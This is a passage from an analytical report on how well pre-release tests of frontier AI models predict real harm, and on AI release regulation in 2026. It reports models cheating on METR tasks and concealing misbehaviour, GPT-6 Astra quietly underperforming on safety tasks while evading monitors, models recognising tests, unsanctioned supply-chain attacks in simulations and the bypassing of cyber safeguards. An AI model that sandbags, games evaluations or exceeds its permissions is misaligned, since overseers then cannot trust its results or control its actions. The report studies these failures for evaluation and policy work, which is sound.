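Real tests are much smaller. Anthropic's alignment audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 sessions. The workarounds that Anthropic's monitoring caught during internal use made up fewer than 0.01% of outputs, so a random sample of 4,100 outputs would have had at most about a one-in-three chance of including even one. The audit had better odds because it was designed to provoke bad behaviour. That is a sensible way to look for rare faults, but it means nobody can turn the number of clean sessions into a failure rate for ordinary use.

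The formula also works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, and if graders notice every failure. If they notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

Independent trials can be hard to obtain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running one task a thousand times is therefore closer to one trial than to a thousand. A developer can easily run a very large number of trials that provide very little evidence about tasks it didn't include.

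METR (2026) estimates that finding the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, the number the formula gives for a 1% failure rate. If the tasks aren't diverse enough, testers may leave out the kind the model would fail. The tasks also have to be nearly perfect. If 2% of them are broken, even a flawless model scores 98% and can't be shown to reach 99%.

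### Why the formula fails against attackers

This arithmetic doesn't apply to attackers, because they search for a fault and then use it every time, while ordinary users run into it only by chance. A safeguard that fails on one request in ten million works very well against random requests, but it won't stop someone who knows which request that is.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in only six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own testers confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious attack method. AISI couldn't properly test that version, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account.

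Average refusal rates are a poor guide to this kind of risk. On OpenAI's own collection of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and Astra refused 91.5%, according to OpenAI. If attempts succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would need 5 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success against Sol, and 26 against Astra. Astra's higher rate is a real improvement, especially if the developer closes accounts that keep trying, and other filters may still stop a request that the model accepts. But an attacker could make 26 attempts in an afternoon. The number of hours skilled attackers need before their first success is a better measure of a safeguard than the share of attacks it blocks.

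### When testers don't bring out the model's best

A capability test can also miss a danger if the testers don't get the model to do its best. In AISI's cyber tests, for example, the model would have seemed less capable with a tenth of the token budget.

Test results also depend on which version of a model is tested. AISI gave its first Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint ten tries at The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and it succeeded three times. A newer checkpoint succeeded six times out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer checkpoint also solved a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before.

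A score of zero is especially easy to misread. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test from September 2026, set the model security challenges at several levels of difficulty:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

In December, AISI reported that Astra had broken into a hardened network every time it completed a run, although Irregular's results had reasonably suggested that the best-defended targets were still out of its reach. The targets were different, so the results can both be correct, and nobody has shown that Irregular's testers did anything wrong. But both models did better on Irregular's hard challenges than on its medium ones, so the difficulty levels are evidently not a very good guide to what models find difficult. That is a reason not to read much into the zeros at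 the top of the scale.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test stops measuring a model's limits once the model can do nearly everything in it. METR's time horizon, one of the most widely cited measures of AI ability, has this problem. METR times human experts on more than a hundred software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

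By February 2026, METR (2026) considered even its enlarged set of tasks nearly used up. It then estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. That interval runs from about one working day to well over a working week, which is too wide to be much help in deciding whether the model can carry out a long project unsupervised.

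In June, METR (2026) had even more trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR caught cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
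| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, reasonably, that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based this mostly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend rather than on its own test.

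Anthropic had a similar problem testing for influence campaigns. Its test gives a model without safeguards simulated social media tools and asks it to run a campaign, such as one to discourage people from voting, while simulated moderators and opponents interfere. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* notes that the test first appeared with Mythos Preview in April. By September, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model had become too capable for the test and the people it targeted were simulated.

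Both reasons are fair, since nobody knows whether fooling a simulated voter predicts fooling a real one. But they also mean that no result could have settled the question. Anthropic set aside a high score, and a low one would have been only mildly reassuring. A developer that doesn't decide beforehand what a high score would mean can run the test in good faith and learn nothing that affects the release.

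Replacing a test that has become too easy takes time. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest simulated network, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave differently than it would in a real situation. The simplest way to look for this recognition, called evaluation awareness, is to read the model's written reasoning, but this misses some cases. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness as significant "and not always verbalized". Anthropic also found that the model's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in ordinary use.

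Anthropic therefore looks inside the model as well. For each transcript in its alignment audit, an AI investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then gives the transcript a score from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means there is no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the signs are weak or unconnected to anything the model did, and 6 or more means they are connected to a concrete choice. cheema lists the share of transcripts that scored at least 6:

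| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures measure how often awareness affected some choice, not how much it changed the model's behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction. Awareness might make the model more careful, or more reckless if it concludes that the scenario isn't real and nobody can get hurt.

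The missing estimate matters because the 43% figure is consistent with both a small error in the audit and a very large one. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly in the 43% of sessions where awareness affects it, and misbehaves in 1% of the others. The audit would then show misbehaviour in 0.57% of sessions, so the true rate would be less than twice the measured one. Most people could accept an error of that size. But suppose the model recognises mainly the scenarios with the most tempting opportunities for serious harm, because those look the most artificial. The audit could then show no serious misbehaviour, however common it might be in real use.

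Researchers could better estimate how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing the internal signs of that awareness, rerunning the same scenarios and comparing the results. They could also build scenarios from records of real work, which are harder for the model to recognise as tests.

A model might also hide what it can do. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on some AI safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

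Good behaviour in tests is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR says it might worry more, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't show whether a model is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour better, because telling the difference requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

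### Two tests of similar misbehaviour

In the test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the tempting targets in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. Readers of that result would expect Astra to be much safer.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI gave it, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 a cybersecurity test and watched whether they attacked outside software that they had no permission to touch. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra did so more often than either of the other models.

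The two tests differ in several ways. AISI turned off the filters that would normally block such attacks, and used language models to simulate everything outside Astra, so no real system was at risk. Astra might have noticed that the setting was artificial. OpenAI had also focused on this sort of failure when it trained Astra, and the model may have learned to leave alone the kind of target OpenAI had in mind without learning to stay within its permissions in general. The second explanation would be more worrying, because it would mean that a developer can improve a model's test results faster than its general behavior.

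Nobody can tell from these two results which explanation is right. But they do show that a perfect score on one alignment test can be weak evidence of how a model will behave in a similar situation, and that it helps to have a second tester build scenarios independently. AISI published its finding on 28 September, when Astra was already on sale.

### Safeguards that keep outsiders out

Good safeguards can make a model harder to test. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the model's filters screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models, and either refused flagged prompts or passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this affected independent tests.

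Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that the filters refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% (second place) when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 55.56% (94th place) when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the filters diverted about 35% of the tasks to another model, sometimes halfway through. Only a separate log recorded the switch, so a careless tester could have credited Fable 5 with the other model's work.

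The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Anyone who uses the model must let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards activate in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is a minor nuisance for most customers, but it is a serious obstacle for anyone checking how dangerous the model is, because the blocked topics are the ones they need to test.

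The filters may still have been the right choice, since most of the affected testers measure how useful a model is, and Anthropic gave a few others, including AISI and METR, separate access for safety testing. But an independent biologist who doubts Anthropic's conclusions about weapons can't check them on the public model. A developer could fix much of this by giving vetted testers an unfiltered version and promising not to keep their questions. METR had a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol, which included a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR had to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

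### Results that changed a decision

Despite these many limits, test results have repeatedly changed what developers did, sometimes to their considerable disadvantage, so the record doesn't support the view that testing is for show.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than "High" for cyber capability. Early tests of Astra led OpenAI to pause some internal work, and it later rated the released model "Critical." Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists some of the restrictions that followed, including stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints. OpenAI took these steps before any outsider had used Astra to attack a real company.

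Tests also led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from the public and later to split Mythos 5 and Fable 5 into two releases. AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, which prompted OpenAI to repair them before launch, though AISI couldn't confirm the repair. These cases are the best answer to people who would rather learn about a model's dangers from its use, because in each case people would have been harmed before developers learned the same thing.

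In all of these cases, though, the testers found something. When nobody runs the relevant test, good results on the other tests count in favour of release, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### The UK's hardest network test

AISI published its most striking result so far on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has stronger defences than the institute's earlier networks. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not deliberately leave a way in for the models to find, so a model had to discover its own. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

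| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models went beyond known techniques, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behavior in its simulated networks before.

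The conditions made the task easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and that no security team was watching the network or responding. AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but there were also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, which probably made the task harder.

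The result is strong evidence that these models can take over a well-defended network from the inside when nobody is fighting back. It provides little evidence about whether they can break in from outside, stay hidden from a competent security team, or do any of this with safeguards on. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. Thesis9 also notes AISI's view that the result is "a floor, not a ceiling", and that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

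Even with the error, the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. A model can meet the definition of Critical by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. GPT-6.2 Astra did something very close to that 12 times in a row.

The timing was less impressive, because customers and critics could not weigh the findings before the release. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, OpenAI launched the model on 17 November, and the public saw the results two weeks later. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since September. OpenAI may well have used the findings itself, since it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter cyber safeguards and extra vetting.

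### Why a pass supports less than a failure

Twelve test runs can establish a danger but can't rule one out. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts, so its true success rate under those conditions is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. If it had failed all 12, the true rate could still have been as high as 22%. At $168 a try, an attacker with a 22% success rate could expect to get in for less than $800.

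A single clear success proves that a model can do something, whatever else the testers got wrong. If the model doesn't succeed, it might be unable to do the task, or it might have deliberately underperformed. The testers might also have used poor prompts, run out of time or tested the wrong task.

How much a pass should reassure people depends on how often the tests catch a danger that is really there. Suppose that before testing, experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that the tests wrongly flag 5% of harmless models:

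| Share of real dangers the tests catch | Chance of danger after a failed test | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 17% |
| 60% | 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 82% | 3% |
| 99% | 83% | 0.3% |

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If the tests catch 60% of dangers, a failure raises that chance to 75%, which should stop most releases, while a pass only lowers it to about 10%. Better tests make a pass much more convincing and a failure slightly more so. If the tests catch only 20% of dangers, a pass is almost no evidence of safety, and a developer who advertises one is misleading people even if everything it says is true.

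Nobody knows which row describes today's tests. The higher rows seem plausible for known kinds of hacking, where testers have good simulated networks and can try for days, and the lower rows seem plausible for hidden misalignment.

A test can also wrongly suggest that a model is dangerous. A setup error like AISI's could have let the models complete tasks beyond their actual abilities, and simulated voters may be easier to fool than real people. Testers can usually check such a result by examining what the model did step by step, but when a test finds no dangerous behavior, they have no such behavior to examine.

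People on both sides of the argument about release tend to resist this conclusion. Developers whose models pass their own tests want more credit than the result deserves. Critics are right that tests can't prove a model is safe, but tests are still useful because finding a danger can stop a bad release.

### Monitoring, model internals and safety margins

Supporters of staged release reply that monitoring makes up for the small number of uses a test can cover. At a billion uses a day, a model reaches 30 million uses in about 43 minutes, so real use quickly reveals faults that no affordable test would find. This is correct for faults that the monitor can detect. But if it detects only one failure in ten, a clean record over *n* uses limits the failure rate to 30/*n* instead of 3/*n*, and if it can't detect a kind of failure at all, more data doesn't help. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's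 underperformance. Detection within 43 minutes may also be too late to prevent irreversible harm.

Examining a model's internal activity is the most promising way to address evaluation awareness and concealment, because it doesn't rely on what the model writes. Anthropic's 43% figure is an example of what this can already reveal. But the figure depends on one AI system's interpretation of another's internal activity, and cheema finds even its basic meaning unclear. Outside testers rarely get the access they would need to check it. For now, these methods are better at raising suspicions about a model than at confirming them or ruling them out.

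The most practical reply is to leave a larger safety margin, which a developer can do by assuming that a model is somewhat more capable than its tests show and protecting it accordingly. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it concluded that the risk would still be low if ability rose quickly for another six months, though it couldn't rule out a sharp break in the trend. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview, which arrived a few months later, was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber ability. The two estimates measure different abilities, and Epoch AI's is quite uncertain, but a six-month margin would probably have been a little too small.

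Margins also have a downside. The wide one that Anthropic chose for Fable 5.1's cyber filters blocks some harmless work. That seems acceptable when testers have measured the danger, even badly. But a margin can't help with a danger that nobody has thought to test for, because there is no score to add it to.

### How to find out whether tests predict harm

Much of this argument continues because nobody has systematically compared test results with what models later do. The scattered evidence is mixed. In a two-week exercise, AISI used frontier models to search its own research platform for faults, and they found several real ones, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. That suggests the skills measured by cyber tests carry over to working systems. But DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a British government account of using AI to scan public code,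 cautions that a model with a high score won't necessarily find and fix real flaws.

In a good experiment, outside testers would write down before each release how often they expect the model to cause particular kinds of trouble per million uses, such as exceeding its permissions or obeying instructions hidden in a web page. After the release, investigators who hadn't seen the predictions would check a random sample of real use, with protections for users' privacy. The samples would have to be large. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, a sample of 30,000 would contain about three cases, which is too few to compare models. A sample of a million would contain about 100.

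After perhaps 20 releases, it would be clear whether models with better test results caused less trouble. If they didn't, supporters of staged release would have a much better case for shortening tests, at least for harms that people can undo. If they did, a developer could no longer dismiss a bad result by saying that tests aren't like real life.

The comparison would be seriously flawed because developers repair or hold back the models that do worst. The released models would have fairly similar scores, so even an excellent test might seem to predict very little. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting faults. A developer would train several copies of a model, give some of them a hidden behavioral fault, and ask testers to identify those copies. The share they caught would show which row of the earlier table applies, though a planted fault might be easier to find than one that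 arises by itself.

Hacking can be tested more directly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that cyber tests include active defenders. Companies could volunteer copies of their networks, defended by their own security staff, and testers could have models with different Zero Energy results attack them. If GPT-6.2 Astra broke into these defended networks no more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, its perfect score would be much less alarming.

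No ethical experiment can do the same for engineered pandemics or a permanent loss of control over AI, because these are the harms that the tests are meant to prevent. Researchers can measure whether a model helps novices with a harmless stand-in task, or whether testers can find a planted fault, but they would still have to rely on argument for the remaining steps between those results and a catastrophe.

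## Whether a government should be able to hold back a release

When a test finds a danger, the developer usually decides whether to release the model anyway. Many supporters of evidence before release want a public authority to be able to overrule the developer, but many supporters of staged release expect such an authority to be slow, poorly informed or political. Both sides can find support in the events of June 2026, when the American government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and got OpenAI to limit a launch, although Congress had passed no law for either purpose.

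### What the law requires in December 2026

A law can require developers to test their models, require them to publish what they find, or let officials stop a release. Most current laws do only some of these things.

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by red teaming, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale by then. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer if it refuses.

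Developers still don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. Under the Code of Practice, their safety report is due only by the day of release, so a request to withdraw a model would normally come after people had started using it.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks with each new frontier model. The law doesn't list any tests, but a developer breaks it by skipping a test promised in its framework. These developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which partly addresses METR's complaint that rules concentrate on release.

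No California official can stop a release. The state's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about what it costs to leave 100,000 chips idle for five hours at the illustrative price used earlier.

Singer and colleagues say the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. So far, it depends more on trust than on verification. They think California still needs to strengthen outside assessment and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

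New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the rest close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and sets a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations.

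Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The institute, which rejected drug-style approval for AI in 2024, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but it doesn't settle what should happen when a published result is alarming.

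| | Duty to test | Duty to publish or report | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, mostly to officials | Yes, usually after the model is on sale |
| California's SB 53 | Only what the developer has promised | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Only what the developer has promised | Yes | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | No | No, on paper |
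| US export controls | No | No | Yes, as Anthropic discovered |

### Which models the laws catch

These laws identify the most powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, its term for the dangers of the most capable models, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers chose this measure because a developer can calculate it before the model exists, and because more computing power has generally produced more capable models.

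The measure now works less well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. This figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a later clarification on social media reported in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). California's law counts that stage too, so Anthropic can't have got under the threshold by leaving it out.

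Under California's law, a model below the threshold isn't a frontier model, however capable it is, so its developer doesn't have to publish a report when releasing it or tell the state about incidents involving it. Kaplan's "most" is consistent with Fable and Mythos being above the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that they are. Nesov puts several earlier Opus models, and possibly Opus 5, below the threshold.

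If that guess is right about Opus 5, the law doesn't cover a model that wrote working exploits in 131 of 250 attempts on the weakened version of Firefox. Anthropic published a system card for Opus 5 anyway, but a competitor with a similar model could legally publish nothing.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably covers most of these models, although Anthropic has given no lower limit for them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable. California has no such provision. Its Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year, starting in January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

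Even the European threshold may not last. Nesov's example supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that training methods from 2026 do the same work with about a third as many. If developers kept finding threefold savings, a model as capable as Fable 5 would drop out of one law after another:

| Threefold savings since Fable 5 | Operations needed | California and New York | EU presumption |
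|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered |
| One | 1 × 10²⁶ | On the line | Covered |
| Two | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Covered |
| Three | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Barely covered |
| Four | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Not covered | Not covered |

A lower threshold could cover too many companies. In October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who formerly advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill that would set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks attributes the bill to Anthropic and thinks it will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". By late November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks was warning that the bill would favor well-funded laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs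 AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) cites his estimate that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Sacks is probably right that the bill would cover small companies. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million, and one of 10²⁵ costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. But Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks's remarks, suggests that some of Anthropic's best models may have used only a few times 10²⁵ operations, so a model trained with about 10²⁵ may not be far behind the leaders.

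A law can use a revenue test to exempt small companies, as California's does for its heavier duties, but a small company with a very capable model then gets lighter treatment. Another option is to attach the duties to the company, so that once a developer has trained one model above the threshold, the law covers every model it releases that is close in capability to its best. That would cover Anthropic's smaller models again, but it wouldn't cover a new developer that had never trained a model above the threshold.

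Lawmakers could also measure the model more directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a raw model predicts text. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss falls when training methods improve, so it reflects progress that a count of operations misses. However, Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which Mythos 5.1 picked up its habit of guessing passwords. A rule based on loss would therefore also need a capability test.

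### The American events of 2026

Federal testing began by agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements didn't include every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. In May 2026, NIST's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made further agreements with developers.

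Meanwhile, the White House was preparing an executive order. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to a client note by the lobbying firm BGR (2026). On 2 June he signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

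Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". If the developer agrees, the government gets access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, whom officials help to select. The public may have to wait longer. Because the test covers only cyber capability, a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify.

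On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the directive told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the two models, and that Anthropic suspended access for all its customers. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A developer that doesn't know its users' nationalities can obey such an order only by suspending everyone's access.

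Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide by the next day (Bove, 2026, in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The interruption lasted 19 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referring to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach forbidden users. It is unclear from that phrase whether Anthropic had improved its safeguards or officials had changed their minds.

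On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It had planned to open the model to everyone but limited the release at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing this as "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, so the restriction lasted about 12 days.

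The think tank sees a stark contradiction between these events and the June order, which disclaims any mandatory licence. But the disclaimer states only that nothing in its own section authorises licensing, and it leaves the government's other powers, including export controls, untouched. The administration may therefore have stayed within the order's wording while doing much of what a licensing authority would do. OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose its best products two weeks earlier, so it had a strong reason to accept a "request".

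### The unpublished framework

The June order also told officials to design the voluntary scheme in detail by 1 August. A White House official said they had met the deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration still hadn't published the design, and more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

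Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release products and which customers get them, without oversight by Congress or the public. The group wants rigorous testing of frontier models but objects to a process that nobody outside can examine.

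The government answered on 30 October, and it refused to release anything, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarises the government's list of what it withheld:

| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 |
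|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling developers which partners may have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The officials' reasons include national security and commercial confidentiality. They argue that the names of trusted partners come from developers' confidential customer lists.

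The messages' dates alone show that officials were approving customers for early access before they had finished writing the rules for doing so. The earliest message is from the day before GPT-5.6's limited launch, about five weeks before the framework was ready. This is good evidence that a kind of licensing already exists, at least for a model's first users. The evidence that officials also decide when the public gets a model is weaker, since it rests mainly on the case of GPT-5.6.

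### Companies judging themselves

The main argument for letting a government stop releases is that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own product, since it profits from the release and sets the thresholds. For example, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the range ran from below the company's limit to well above it. Anthropic itself decided what that meant for the company.

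Anthropic accepts part of this argument. A few days after losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it still supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Its support suggests a developer can accept such a power. It may also expect the process to restrain its competitors.

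Critics reply that officials have interests too. People will blame a regulator for a disaster it allowed but seldom for a cure it delayed, so it may hold back too many releases. This bias is real, and it is the opposite of the developer's. The damage would be limited if the power to hold back a release expired after a few weeks unless officials produced evidence.

Critics from both parties worry about political abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It also fears that officials could secretly demand political changes to a model's answers. The think tank gives no evidence that any of this has happened. But when the administration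 imposed the June controls, it was already in a bitter legal fight with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, so it's easy to see why people suspect a grudge.

The think tank, a critic of this administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same. Nobody outside the government can tell, because it hasn't published the evidence. Officials have a good reason to keep the questions in a hacking test secret, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. But test questions probably don't make up most of the seven pages, and officials have a much weaker reason to hide who decides, how long the process takes and how a company can appeal.

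The fear of abuse is therefore a strong argument against an unwritten power, but a weaker one against a power that Congress has defined. Refusing to pass a law wouldn't remove the danger, since the events of June happened without one.

### Skill, staff and capture

A regulator that can't understand the models it reviews may block the wrong ones. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing budgets and doesn't make clear what resources agencies will have to design their tests. It also warns that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that federal computers holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

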